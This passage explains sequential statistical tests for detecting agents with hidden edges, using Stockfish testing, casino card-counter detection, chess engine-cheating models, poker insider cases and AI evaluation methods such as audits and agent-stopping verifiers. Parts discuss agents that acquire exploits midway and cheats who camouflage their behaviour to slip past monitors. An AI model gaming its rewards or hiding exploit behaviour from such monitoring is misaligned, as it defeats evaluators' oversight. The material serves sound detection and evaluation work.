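A test that has to detect every edge, however small, needs a mixture that extends down to zero. Its threshold must stay above σ√(2n ln ln n), which a fair game keeps approaching, so the detection time grows slightly faster than 1/d². The difference is small in practice, because ln ln n is 2.4 at 61,800 trials and only 3.3 at a trillion.

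To estimate an edge as well as detect it, the evaluator can run a separate e-process against each possible value of the edge and keep the values not yet rejected. These values form a *confidence sequence*, a range that the evaluator updates after each trial and that has a 95% chance of containing the true edge throughout the test. An ordinary 95% interval is narrower but has that chance only at one sample size fixed in advance. With a common method that uses a normal mixture of stakes, the confidence sequence is about ±3.0 standard errors at the sample size for which the evaluator tunes it, compared with ±1.96 for the ordinary interval. After 61,800 coin bets, that is ±0.012 instead of ±0.008.

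### How Stockfish tests small improvements

The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, use a version of Wald's test on almost every change they make. Fishtest, the project's public testing system, uses volunteers' computers to play the changed program against the current one. According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a change meant to make the program stronger must pass one test at 10 seconds a game plus a tenth of a second per move, then another with six times as much time.

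Fishtest measures strength in *normalized Elo*, which is the signal-to-noise ratio per game multiplied by about 347. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the hypotheses as 0 and 2 points for the first test, and 0.5 and 2.5 points for the second. A gap of 2 points corresponds to d = 0.0058, a smaller signal than in the coin bet. Both tests stop when the log-likelihood ratio reaches +2.94 or −2.94, where 2.94 is ln(0.95/0.05), so both error rates are 5%. A change that makes no difference at either speed has a 5% chance of passing the first test and about a 1.2% chance of passing the second, so about one such change in 1,700 would pass both.

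A successful change typically needs many games to pass. One example is the change in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026), a page on a site that rates new versions of Stockfish. It passed the first test after 89,472 games and the second after 95,880. In the first test it won 23,291 games, lost 22,895 and drew the rest, which is a score of 50.2%, or a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.009.

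Pairing the games nearly halved the length of the February test. The two programs play each opening twice, once with each colour, so an opening that favours White helps both equally. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes how the system scores each pair as a single result with five possible outcomes. In the February test, the variance calculated from the pairs was 51% of what it would have been if the games were independent. Fishtest estimates this variance as the games come in, because nobody knows it beforehand.

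The number of games a test needs varies widely with the true strength of the change. One change in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251228-1359* (2025) had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.037 and passed its first test after 14,992 games. Another, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026), slowed the program down and failed after 376,800 games. That test was set up to distinguish a loss of 1.75 points from a gain of 0.25. The measured loss of about 1.2 points was not far from the midpoint, where Wald's test is slowest.

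Developers use those looser bounds for simplifications and some other changes that only have to do no harm. In Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1309* (2026), a change that helps the program find checkmates passed the longer test despite losing 16 more games than it won out of 253,488. This result is good evidence against a loss of 1.75 points, though it doesn't show an improvement.

Stopping at a threshold also distorts the estimated size of an edge. A test that passes has stopped at a high point, so Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* warns that strength estimates for passing changes are too high on average. When these changes are later measured together in a fixed-length match, the gain is usually smaller than the sum of their individual estimates. The same bias affects any evaluator who stops when an agent is flagged and reports its average reward up to that point as its edge. A confidence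 sequence remains valid even when the evaluator stops this way.

### An agent that gains its edge midway

An honest agent may find an exploit only after a long time, or a software update may introduce one. The tests so far are slow to detect such a change because they combine the new evidence with all the agent's earlier honest results. After 100,000 coin bets without an edge, the logarithm of the 1% gambler's wealth has fallen by 5 on average, which leaves less than one-hundredth of a unit. If the agent then gains an edge of 0.01, the gambler needs about 160,000 more bets to reach 20 units, instead of the 60,000 it would need if it had started betting then.

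The *CUSUM*, or cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, solves this by discarding evidence in the agent's favour. After each reward x, the evaluator updates

C = max(0, previous C + (Δ/σ²)(x − Δ/2))

and raises an alarm when C reaches a threshold h. Since C never falls below zero, an agent can't build up credit through honest play.

In return, the evaluator has to give up the lifetime limit on false alarms. C keeps restarting from zero, so it will eventually cross any threshold even in a fair game, and the evaluator can only choose how often this happens. For small edges, the average time to a false alarm is about 2(eʰ − h − 1)/d² trials. If an edge begins when C is zero, the least favourable moment, detecting it takes an average of about 2(h − 1 + e⁻ʰ)/d² trials.

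| Threshold h | Average bets to a false alarm | Average bets to detect an edge of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 million | 60,000 |
| 6 | 7.9 million | 100,000 |
| 8 | 59 million | 140,000 |

False alarms become exponentially rarer as h rises, while the delay before a real alarm grows only in proportion to h. An evaluator who monitors many bets can therefore make false alarms very rare without waiting too long for a real one.

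*E-detectors* extends the idea to cases where the evaluator can't write down exact likelihoods. In one version, a new gambler with one unit joins at every trial, and the evaluator adds up all the gamblers' wealth. If the alarm goes off when the sum reaches one million, the average time to a false alarm is at least one million trials. Zhou and colleagues use a variant in which the gamblers' starting amounts add up to one unit. The sum is then an ordinary e-process and keeps the lifetime limit of α, but detection is slower because each gambler starts with so little.

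### Continuous checks on AI systems

Zhou and colleagues (May 2026) developed their variant for auditors who search an AI system for weak spots. These auditors often label only 10 to 50 cases and choose each case based on earlier results, which rules out a fixed-sample test. The null hypothesis is that the system reaches a target accuracy on every group that makes up at least 5% of its inputs. In each round, the auditor picks a group that looks weak, bets that the system will do worse than the target there, and labels a random case from the group. If the null hypothesis is true, no way of choosing groups gives the auditor an advantage.

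One experiment applied this to a language-model system that extracts social information, such as a patient's housing situation, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. The target was 83%. The auditor could not see the categories, but it learned to concentrate on the weak ones. The most powerful test updated its estimate of the failure rate as it went and spread its bets over possible starting times, because the auditor needed time to learn where the failures were.

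In simulations on science questions, an auditor who already knew the weak group needed only 15 to 25 cases to expose it, because the failures were large. With a target of 83% accuracy, the detection-time formula gives about 17 cases for a category with 58% accuracy, but about 2,200 for one with 81%. The method lets an auditor search flexibly and still draw legitimate conclusions, but it doesn't make small gaps easier to detect.

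The auditor can also bet against the claim that its search will find a failing group, and the system passes the audit if the auditor wins. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully do this before the auditor has spent its preset search budget, because the search might still find a failing group. A pass also depends on how good the search was. In the simulations, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed systems with a planted weakness.

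*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) applies sequential testing within a single task. A second model, the *verifier*, scores each step that an agent takes, and the software uses these scores to decide whether to stop the attempt. The null hypothesis is that the attempt will succeed. The method uses a few hundred past attempts to estimate how much more probable a sequence of scores is in failed attempts than in successful ones, and stops the agent when that ratio becomes too high.

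Ville's threshold of 1/α isn't reliable here, because the ratio is only an estimate. On two of the three datasets in the main comparison, a version of it stopped more successful attempts than it should have. Sadhuka and colleagues instead set the threshold using the ratio's highest value in each successful past attempt. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, with a false alarm limit of 40%, their method stopped 78% of failing attempts and 31% of successful ones. Stopping whenever the verifier's raw score fell below 0.4 stopped 84% of failing attempts, but also 60% of successful ones. On a set of mathematics problems, early stopping used 84% of the tokens and kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy.

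A limit of 40% may suit an evaluator who wants to save computing costs, but not one who is going to accuse an agent of cheating. Stricter limits need far more past data. With the experiments' settings, a 5% limit requires at least 116 successful past attempts, and a 0.1% limit requires more than 10,000.

*CELEUS* (June 2026) uses confidence sequences to decide when an evaluator has marked enough of a model's answers. It combines continuous checking with the idea behind control variates. A small model first predicts the mark for every question in a large pool. The software then samples questions, and is more likely to pick those whose predicted marks seem likely to be wrong. For each question it picks, it obtains the true mark and corrects the overall estimate by the prediction error divided by the probability of having picked that question. Dividing by this probability keeps the estimate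 unbiased even though the questions are not picked uniformly.

On three standard tests, *CELEUS* narrowed the range for a model's error rate to 5 percentage points after 3,156 to 5,840 marked answers, 54% to 62% fewer than a basic e-process needed. In a simulation, the range missed the true value 2.1% of the time. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, adapts to the data without fully correcting for that adaptation, and missed 16.1% of the time despite a nominal rate of 5%. Continuous checking still requires more marked answers than a fixed sample. An evaluator who fixed the sample in advance and marked randomly chosen answers would need at most about 1,540 for an ordinary interval of the same width.

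### Why the baseline still has to be right

Ville's inequality lets the evaluator choose when to stop, but it requires a correct null hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, the reward must average no more than the baseline on every trial, *given everything that has happened so far*. A set of tasks that runs from easy to hard violates this even if the baseline is right for the whole set. The agent scores above the baseline on the early tasks, so the wealth may reach 20 and the evaluator stops before the hard tasks can bring it back down. Shuffling the tasks removes the problem.

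Differences between training runs cause another kind of error. If the baseline is the average of all agents a training method produces, an e-process can correctly flag an above-average agent even though the method has not improved.

An error in the baseline does the most damage, because its effect keeps growing for as long as testing continues. *Asymptotic e-processes* (Massiani, Schulze and Mollenhauer, 2026) studies e-processes whose null hypothesis is only approximately right. If each bet has an expected return of 1 + ε instead of 1, the expected wealth after n bets is (1 + ε)ⁿ, so the guarantee lasts only while nε is small. Suppose the coin bet pays every player 0.001 more than the evaluator thinks. For the gambler staking 1%, ε is 0.00001, and Ville's limit on false alarms rises from 5% to 5.5% over 10,000 bets and to 13.6% over 100,000.

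The actual false alarm rate in this example levels off at about 9% because a 1% stake is too large to profit from such a small error. A mixture that includes stakes below 0.2% would profit from the error and eventually flag every ordinary agent. If the error is 0.005 or more, the 1% gambler will also eventually flag every ordinary agent.

An evaluator who knows roughly how large the baseline's error could be can allow for it. If the error is at most 0.002, they subtract 0.002 from every reward and run the test on the results. An ordinary agent then has no advantage left to detect. An agent with an advantage of 0.01 keeps at least 0.008, which takes up to 56% more trials to detect.

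## Why does watching decisions work faster than watching winnings?

The tests so far judge an agent by its rewards, where chance hides a small edge for thousands of trials. Often the evaluator can also see what the agent decided before chance affected the reward. For example, a gambler's winnings depend on the cards, but the gambler alone chooses how much to bet. If an exploit works only when the agent makes particular decisions, the evaluator can look for those decisions directly. Casinos do this to confirm that a customer is counting cards.

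### Bets that follow the count

In blackjack, each player tries to finish closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. The cards are dealt from a *shoe*, a box that holds several shuffled decks. Used cards stay out until the next shuffle, so the odds change as the shoe empties. They are better for the player when a high proportion of the remaining cards are tens, face cards and aces. In the common Hi-Lo system, a card counter adds 1 for every card from 2 to 6 dealt, subtracts 1 for every ten, face card or ace, and ignores the rest. The counter then divides the total by the number of decks left to get the *true count*. For example, a total of +6 is a true count of +1 with six decks left and +2 with three left. The counter bets the minimum when the true count is low and far more when it is high.

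According to *The Costly Myths About Blackjack Card Counting* (Zender and Uyal, 2025), a professional card counter gains about 1% of the money wagered. About 80% of that advantage comes from the size of the bets, and the rest comes from playing some hands differently when the count is unusual.

Werthamer's figures implied that a casino would need to track a counter's winnings for about 80,000 rounds to detect the counting. That would take over 1,300 hours at a six-player table, which plays about 60 hands an hour, or about 380 hours if the customer played alone at 209 hands an hour.

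A counter's changing bets add to the noise. Suppose the house has a 1% advantage in 80% of rounds, when the counter bets 1 unit, and the player has a 2% advantage in the other 20%, when the counter bets 8. The average bet is 2.4 units and the average gain is

0.2 × 8 × 0.02 − 0.8 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.024 units,

which is 1% of the money wagered. A customer who bet 2.4 units on every round would lose 0.4% of it. The counter is therefore 0.0336 units a round ahead of that customer. But the result of a hand has a standard deviation of about 1.15 times the bet, so the large bets raise the overall figure to about 4.2 units. To detect the difference from winnings, the casino would need about 98,000 rounds.

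The same arithmetic shows where else to look. For any bettor, ignoring changes in how they play their hands,

average gain = (average bet × average advantage) + covariance of bet and advantage.

The house has the advantage on average, so the first term is negative. A counter can make money only if the covariance is large enough to outweigh it. The casino can measure how bets change with the count without waiting to see who wins the hands.

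In the example, an ordinary customer who bets large in a random fifth of the rounds has a 1 in 3,125 chance of betting large at five favourable counts in a row. The counter takes about 25 rounds to do this.

Real counters are less regular, so a casino would use the correlation r between bets and the count. A standard method, Fisher's transformation, converts r to ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3) after n independent rounds. The number of rounds needed is 3 plus 6.18 divided by the square of the transformed correlation.

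| Correlation between bet and count | Rounds at α = 5%, power 80% | Time at 60 rounds an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 617 | 10 hours |
| 0.3 | 68 | 1 hour 8 minutes |
| 0.6 | 16 | 16 minutes |
| 0.9 | 6 | 6 minutes |

These numbers are somewhat optimistic, because the count drifts slowly and players tend to change their bets in runs, so neighbouring rounds aren't independent. An experiment by Zutis and Hoey, in *Who's Counting?*, gives some idea of how much this matters. Their system used an overhead stereo camera to read the cards and estimate each bet from the height of the chip stack. To test the detection rule, they played 30 games of 20 rounds each and counted cards in half of them. In the games without counting, the correlations ranged from −0.62 to 0.44. Their typical distance from zero was 0.34, whereas independent rounds would give about 0.23. If that holds more generally, detecting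 a correlation of 0.3 takes about 150 rounds instead of 68, which is still some 650 times fewer than you would need using winnings.

When the player counted cards, 13 of the 15 correlations were 0.62 or higher. The other two were 0.27 and 0.32, because the count stayed negative in both games and the player had no reason to raise a bet. A low correlation in such a game is therefore no evidence that a customer isn't counting.

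Counters can try to hide by making some large bets at the wrong time. In one of Zutis and Hoey's trials, a player made extremely large bets in the first few hands before counting normally, and the system still caught them in fewer than 20 hands. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Computer Card Counter Detects Human Card Counters*, calls this "just a signal-to-noise problem". If random camouflage adds as much variance to the bets as the count does, a correlation of 0.9 falls to 0.64, and detection takes 14 independent rounds instead of 6. The camouflage also costs the counter money, since the house has the advantage on most of the extra bets.

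### How casinos confirm a suspicion

Many casinos have not used this evidence. Bill Zender, a former Nevada gaming agent and professional card counter who now advises casinos, once asked a group of surveillance staff how they decided to stop a customer from playing. In *Confirming a Suspected Player is Counting Cards*, Zender (2013) recalls that they agreed on two criteria: the customer was winning and was varying the bets.

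Winning does not separate card counters from other customers very well. Zender and Uyal estimate that a professional wins about 60% of sessions. The recreational player in Werthamer's comparison won 46%, so a professional is only about 1.3 times as likely to win a session. Rose (2020), in *Card Counting by Casinos*, notes that casinos would often exclude anyone who had a long winning streak.

Varying bets are common too. For the undergraduate thesis *Catching Card Counters* (2016), French and six other observers recorded the largest bet that players made in each set of ten hands at a Connecticut casino, covering 1,260 hands. French then simulated four betting plans that counters use. The distribution of largest bets did not differ significantly between the simulated counters and the real customers. The groups did differ in how often they bet $75 or more, and French recommends watching for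 such bets. But counters who limited themselves to five times the minimum bet made them less often than ordinary customers did, so that rule would flag ordinary customers more often than those counters. To tell the two apart, the casino has to know what the count was when the customer made the large bet.

Zender describes another poor test from his time as a pit manager in Las Vegas in the 1980s. New managers ordered dealers to cut the shoe in half for anyone who was betting heavily and winning, which leaves a counter fewer cards to exploit. If the customer left, the managers concluded that they had driven off a professional. Ordinary customers also resent the change and leave, so the managers could learn very little from the reaction.

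Zender recommends *charting*, which means writing down each bet beside the true count. The evaluator should chart at least four shoes, preferably some with mostly high counts and some with mostly low ones. Shoes that stay near neutral are less useful because the correlation between bets and counts is hard to measure when the count barely changes. Zender trusts charting as much as he trusts expensive detection software, but only a few people at his seminar said their casinos used either.

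One early software system, MindPlay, used 14 cameras per table to read invisible barcodes on the cards. Zutis and Hoey report that it cost $20,000 a table and was slow and unreliable, and that the company closed in 2005. MIT Technology Review described a table that logged every card, bet and decision, and updated its estimate of the player's skill after each one.

A more recent design comes from KX, which sells database software. *Streaming analytics with kdb+*, by Rafferty and Subherwal, compares each player's bets with the counts from 23 known systems. In its example, a simulated counter's bets had a correlation of 0.98 with the right count, and a simulated random player's had 0.31. This vendor's demonstration used computer players, one of which doubled its bet after every win. It shows that the software can recognise a program that follows a counting system almost perfectly, but not how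 well it would do against people who make mistakes and try to hide their counting. The random player's 0.31 also suggests that a casino should not flag a customer at 0.3 after a short session.

### Comparing chess moves with an engine's

A chess player can cheat by consulting an *engine*, a program that plays far better than any human. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan developed the standard statistical test for such cheating. In *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (2012), Regan argues for judging moves instead of results, partly because there are more of them. A professional may play only 50 games in a year, but those games contain about 1,500 important decisions.

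Watching decisions gives a larger sample than watching results, but each decision reveals less about skill, because strong and weak players choose the same move much of the time. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a lead of 100 points gives the stronger player an expected score of about 64%. From 1,490 moves in the 1987 world championship match, Regan estimated the standard of play to within 82 points either way, or 115 after allowing for errors in the model. The results of 50 games against evenly matched opponents would give a margin of about 80 points, so thirty times as many observations added no precision in this case.

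Regan's model shows how small the differences are. An engine first assigns a value to every legal move. The probability of playing a worse move is a power of the probability p₀ of playing the best one:

p = p₀^k, with k = e^((δ/s)^c).

Here δ is the loss in value, which the model shrinks when one side is already far ahead. The player's rating determines s, the sensitivity to small differences, and c, the consistency in avoiding large mistakes. (The 2012 draft prints the exponent with a minus sign, which would make worse moves more probable.) Suppose a position has only two moves and one is worse by δ = 0.1. With Regan's fitted values, a 2700-rated player finds the better move 69% of the time and a 1600-rated player finds it 64% of the time.

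Moves become much more useful when the question is whether a player is copying an engine. Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, compares the model to a 1,000-sided die for each position, with every legal move painted on a number of sides that matches its probability. If p_t is the probability that an honest player of a given rating picks the engine's first choice on move t, and M is the number of times the player actually did so, the score is

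z = (M − Σp_t) / √(Σp_t(1 − p_t)).

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the player's matches with the engine's choices exceed expectation. Regan corrects it because neighbouring moves often belong to one plan and so are not fully independent.

The probabilities have to reflect the positions that the player faced. *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025) says that a player rated near 2100 matches the engine on about 50 moves in 100. If every move is a coin flip, a player of that strength who matches 62 is 2.4 standard deviations above expectation. But if 40 of the positions had an obvious best move, which the player would find 95% of the time, and the other 60 were hard, with a 40% chance each, the expected number of matches is 38 + 24 = 62, exactly what the player scored. Regan therefore uses a quick screening test, based on broad averages, only to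 decide whom to examine. The full test takes hours of computing per game, and its most common finding is that the player's positions were more clear-cut than usual.

FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), the rules of the international chess federation, approve only Regan's method. They combine how often the player's moves match the engine's first choice, how often they match any equally good move, and the average scaled loss. If the combined z is above 5.00 in face-to-face chess, or 4.25 online, the player is presumed to have cheated and has to rebut the presumption. A z of 2.50 can support a case that has other evidence, such as a hidden phone. The thresholds are so high partly because many players are tested and few of them cheat.

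Suppose a player takes a share f of their moves from an engine, and would have found half of those moves anyway. The match rate rises from 50% to 50% + f/2. The standard deviation per move is 0.5, so the signal-to-noise ratio d equals f. With a threshold of z = 5 and 80% power, detection takes about (5 + 0.842)²/f², or 34/f² moves.

| Share of moves from the engine | Moves needed | Games of 30 moves |
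|---|---|---|
| One in two | 140 | 5 |
| One in five | 850 | 28 |
| One in ten | 3,400 | 114 |
| One in thirty | 31,000 | 1,000 |

The test quickly catches someone who copies constantly, but it has no realistic chance of catching someone who copies once a game. Even that little help can matter a great deal. In Keren's (2026) *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, which matched engines of equal strength, one move of outside help raised a side's average score from 0.51 to 0.71, and two moves raised it to 0.82.

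For a gain that large, results are the better evidence. At a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, detecting a rise from 0.51 to 0.71 takes about 40 games using results and about 185 using the count of matching moves. But the results would not show whether the player had help or had improved. A low z is also inconclusive. Regan found that Hans Niemann, a grandmaster at the centre of a 2022 cheating dispute, had played within the range expected for his rating, but Time reported that Regan was not exonerating him.

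### Do the good moves come at the right moments?

Regan's score adds up the matches and so ignores their order. *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) tests whether a player's accuracy rises when positions become hard. An honest player usually makes more mistakes in difficult positions. Someone who consults an engine only when in trouble may make fewer, even if their average accuracy looks ordinary.

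Their main measure multiplies the quality of each move, q_t, by a weight that depends on the difficulty c of the neighbouring positions:

A = ½ Σ q_t(c_{t−1} − c_{t+1}).

If five moves have difficulties 1, 1, 3, 1 and 1, the middle three have weights −1, 0 and +1. A good move just before the hard position lowers A, and a good move just after it raises A. For an honest player these effects roughly cancel, so A averages about zero.

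Turk and Polson convert each game into a p-value, the probability that honest play would look at least as unusual. An e-process then accumulates the evidence, so an organiser can check after every game. An unremarkable game with a p-value of 0.5 multiplies the evidence by 0.64, and one with a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 4.45. The test flags the player when the product reaches 100, so its false alarm rate is at most 1%. In one simulated match, it flagged the player at the tenth game, and almost all of the evidence came from two very unusual games.

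The test was tried only on simulated players, each with a parameter that sets how strongly move quality depends on the difficulty of the position before the move. Each match lasted up to 60 games.

| Setting of the dial | Share of matches in which the test flags the player |
|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 0 of 400 |
| 0.15 (subtle help) | 0.8% |
| 0.30 (mild) | 2.5% |
| 0.50 (moderate) | 46% |
| 0.70 (blatant) | 98% |

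In a second experiment, the simulated cheats took engine moves only after the hardest positions. Over 40 games, the test had almost no power against players who did this on five or fewer of their 40 moves per game. It caught 15% of those who did it on eight moves, 79% on twelve and all of them on twenty. Turk and Polson warn that failing to trigger the test is not evidence of innocence.

More games would not necessarily let the e-process detect mild help. The logarithm of the evidence falls by 0.295 per game for an honest player and rises by only 0.029 for moderate help, so for mild help it probably still falls. In that case, the e-process loses evidence the way a gambler loses money by betting too much on a real but small advantage. Part of the weakness comes from how the games are combined, not from the moves themselves. At the moderate setting, A differs between honest and assisted games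 by 0.57 standard deviations, so a fixed-sample test on A alone, with the same 1% false alarm rate, would catch 80% of these players in about 31 games.

Turk and Polson also compared their measure with one similar to Regan's, based on average quality and match rate. The figures below are the probability that a randomly chosen assisted game looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

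| Type of help | Averages only | Order of moves | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little on every move | 100% | 59% | 99% |
| Best moves shifted to the hardest positions, averages unchanged | 49% | 95% | 94% |

The simulation favours the order-based test in the second row, because Turk and Polson built the cheats to show the pattern it measures. Their formula responds to help that arrives one move after a hard position. It gives no weight to a brilliant move in the hard position itself when the positions on either side are equally easy. Honest players may also produce the delayed pattern, for example if a difficult position makes them slow down and think. Only real games that include some known cases of assistance could show how often that happens.

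### Poker players who could see hidden cards

In two online poker cases in the 2000s, insiders saw their opponents' face-down cards. On the site Absolute Poker, players became suspicious of an account called Potripper and asked the company for a tournament's records. The company sent a file that included everyone's hidden cards, apparently by accident.

Freakonomics' *The Absolute Poker Cheating Scandal Blown Wide Open* describes what the file showed. The account folded its first two hands. Then an observer joined the table, and for the next 20 minutes the account never folded before the *flop*, the first three shared cards. When it next did, another player was holding a pair of kings. If those 20 minutes contained about 20 hands, even a reckless player who folded one hand in five would have had only a 1% chance of folding none of them. The streak alone proves little, because reckless players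 exist, but a reckless player would have no reason to fold just when an opponent has kings.

The company later admitted a breach of its internal security and refunded $1.6 million, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyer Poker Pros Helped Solve Online Betting Scandals*. In the other case, on UltimateBet, a player who had lost $70,000 to an account called NioNio went through the records with a colleague. They found that the account won repeatedly and rarely lost, and later identified seven more suspicious accounts. UltimateBet found that former employees had altered the software to show them the cards.

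Winnings alone were enough to raise suspicion at UltimateBet because the edge was so large. With the noise that Burch and colleagues measured in no-limit poker, an account that won 100 big blinds per 100 hands would stand out after about 1,000 hands, while a strong professional's edge would take hundreds of thousands of hands to detect.

At Absolute Poker, decisions gave more specific evidence of cheating than winnings did. A very high win rate could come from extraordinary skill, but skill doesn't reveal a face-down card. An honest player's choices cannot depend on the opponent's hidden cards once the evaluator accounts for everything the player could see, including the opponent's bets. The evaluator can therefore test for that dependence without first working out how good an honest player could be. Chess has no equally clear test, because strong honest players also find many of the engine's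 moves, and Regan needs a detailed model of human skill to estimate how many.

### How much more information is there in a decision?

Suppose an exploit changes an agent's decisions but not the rules that turn decisions into rewards. Write S for the situation, D for the decision and X for the reward. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between an exploiting agent and an honest one splits into two parts:

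KL(S, D, X) = KL(S, D) + KL(X | S, D).

The last term compares the two agents' rewards when they make the same decision in the same situation. Those rewards have the same distribution, so the term is zero. A complete record of situations and decisions therefore contains all the evidence, and the rewards alone contain at most as much. In practice they contain far less, because luck affects them after the decision is made.

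For the blackjack counter who bets 1 or 8 units, the winnings provide a divergence of about 0.00003 per round. If bets and counts are roughly normal with correlation r, the divergence between that pattern and betting unrelated to the count is −½ ln(1 − r²), or 0.047 for r = 0.3. Recording the bet and count for one round then provides about as much evidence as 1,500 rounds of winnings, ignoring dependence between rounds.

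This works only if S includes the information that the exploit uses. A casino that records bets but not cards sees only that a card counter varies their bets, as thousands of other customers do. Likewise, if an agent can partly predict the coin, its calls show no pattern unless the evaluator knows what information predicts the flips.

The last term is also nonzero if the exploit changes the payouts. A bug that sometimes adds 10 units to a win doesn't show up in the bets, so the evaluator has to look at the rewards to find it.

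Regan and Haworth (2011) suggest in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* that their approach could work in other settings where each choice has a well-defined value. An evaluator can also create informative situations, as Roth and colleagues did by planting flaws in text games.

### Exploits that nobody has modelled

A test of decisions can miss an exploit completely if the evaluator is looking for a different one. The KX software compares bets with 23 counting systems, so it can miss a player who uses another system. Comparing Phil Ivey's bets with the count would not have exposed him either, because he was reading the backs of the cards. He was playing a form of baccarat, and Zender says in *Second Opinion* that nobody can profitably count cards for baccarat's main bets.

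Even a known exploit can go unnoticed in an unfamiliar form. Zender reviewed the play of a high-stakes blackjack player, an advanced card counter who always surrendered weak hands when the dealer showed an eight or higher, giving up half the bet. This looks like poor play, and it costs money when the bets are small. But the player bet up to 50 times the minimum at high counts, where surrendering saved more than it had cost. Zender confirmed that this was a real counting strategy only after finding it in a book.

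Zender also reports that in every case of marked cards, the betting and playing patterns revealed the cheating, even when nobody could see the marks without special equipment. But this can cover only the cases that somebody discovered, so it probably leaves out cheats whose bets looked normal.

Winnings reveal an edge more slowly than decisions do, but an observer can use them without a theory of how the agent gets its edge, so they can prompt a search for its source. Most such searches will find nothing. Casinos send Zender recordings of customers whose wins have made managers uneasy, and about 90% of these customers turn out to be ordinary people playing by the rules.

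An evaluator can also average several tests of decisions with a test of winnings, just as a mixture test averages different stakes. With 23 tests for known exploits and one for winnings, growth in any one of them is enough to raise the alarm if it reaches 480-fold, instead of the 20-fold needed when a test is used alone. This takes only about twice as many rounds, so a counter whose bets closely follow one of the 23 systems would still be caught within a few shoes. An exploit that none of the 23 tests covers could be found only through the winnings test, which would take well over a thousand hours at a full table for a 1% edge in blackjack.

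## What changes when many agents are screened?

Lotteries, casinos and AI developers usually have many agents to check. A lottery may search for suspicious winners among millions of players, and a developer may compare hundreds of models or prompts. Suppose an evaluator runs the fixed-sample coin test on 1,000 agents, none of which has an edge. Each agent makes 61,800 bets, and the evaluator flags any that finishes more than 409 units ahead. This threshold has a 5% false alarm rate, so about 50 agents will exceed it by luck.

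The luckiest of them will almost certainly look better than a typical agent with a real edge. The highest of 1,000 independent normal values is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which here is a gain of about 800 units. An agent with an edge of 0.01 gains only 618 on average. But if the luckiest agent made another 61,800 bets, its expected gain would be zero. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. Picking the best of many noisy results also selects for good luck, so the winner's score overstates its true quality.

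### The Bonferroni correction

If an evaluator tests m agents that have no edge, each at a false alarm rate of α, and the results are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − α)^m.

For independent tests at α = 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 64% with 20 tests and over 99% with 100, as *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) points out. Screening more agents raises the overall false alarm rate much as testing one agent repeatedly does.

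The *Bonferroni correction* tests each agent at α/m instead of α. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of any false alarm is at most m × α/m = α. This holds even if the agents' results depend on one another. For 1,000 agents and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, the correction tests each agent at 0.005%, which raises the threshold from 1.645 to 3.89 standard deviations.

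| Agents screened | False alarm rate for each | Trials per agent at 90% power | Coin bets per agent (d = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 8.6/d² | 85,600 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 14.9/d² | 149,000 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 20.9/d² | 209,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 26.8/d² | 268,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000005% | 43.7/d² | 437,000 |

Screening a thousand agents instead of one takes only about three times as many trials per agent. The probability that a normal variable exceeds z falls roughly as e^(−z²/2), so a small rise in the threshold makes false alarms far rarer. Each tenfold increase in the number of agents adds about 6/d² trials per agent. With an e-process, the threshold rises from 20 to 20,000 for a thousand agents, but detection time grows only 3.3-fold because it depends on the threshold's logarithm.

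If the evaluator can't collect more than the original 85,600 bets, the correction's stricter threshold cuts the power from 90% to 17%.

Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary when results are correlated. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares ways of correcting tests in which many models answer the same questions. Testing every pair of 20 models takes 190 comparisons, but these share much of their random variation. Resampling methods such as Westfall–Young account for this by shuffling the models' labels many times and recording the largest difference each time. They flag only observed differences that exceed 95% of those maxima.

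### How many of the flags are right?

A flagged agent's chance of having an edge also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all agents that have one. Suppose one agent in 1,000 has an edge, and the test has a 1% false alarm rate and 80% power. Among 100,000 agents, 100 have an edge, and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 999 of the other 99,900. So only 80 of the 1,079 flagged agents, about 7%, have an edge. An organisation that acts on every flag will mostly punish agents that were only lucky.

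Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.01% makes 89% of the flags correct, but it roughly doubles the number of trials for every agent. The evaluator can instead repeat the original test, with new trials, on only the 1,079 flagged agents, which adds about 1% to the total number of trials. Of these, the second round will flag about 64 of the 80 agents with the exploit and 10 of the 999 without it. This makes 86% of the final flags correct, but the evaluator misses about 16 more agents with the exploit.

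The evaluator can also control the share of wrong flags directly. The *false discovery rate* is the expected value of V/max(R, 1), where R is the number of flagged agents and V is the number flagged wrongly. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure of 1995:

1. Calculate each agent's p-value.
2. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m.
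4. Flag the k agents with the smallest p-values.

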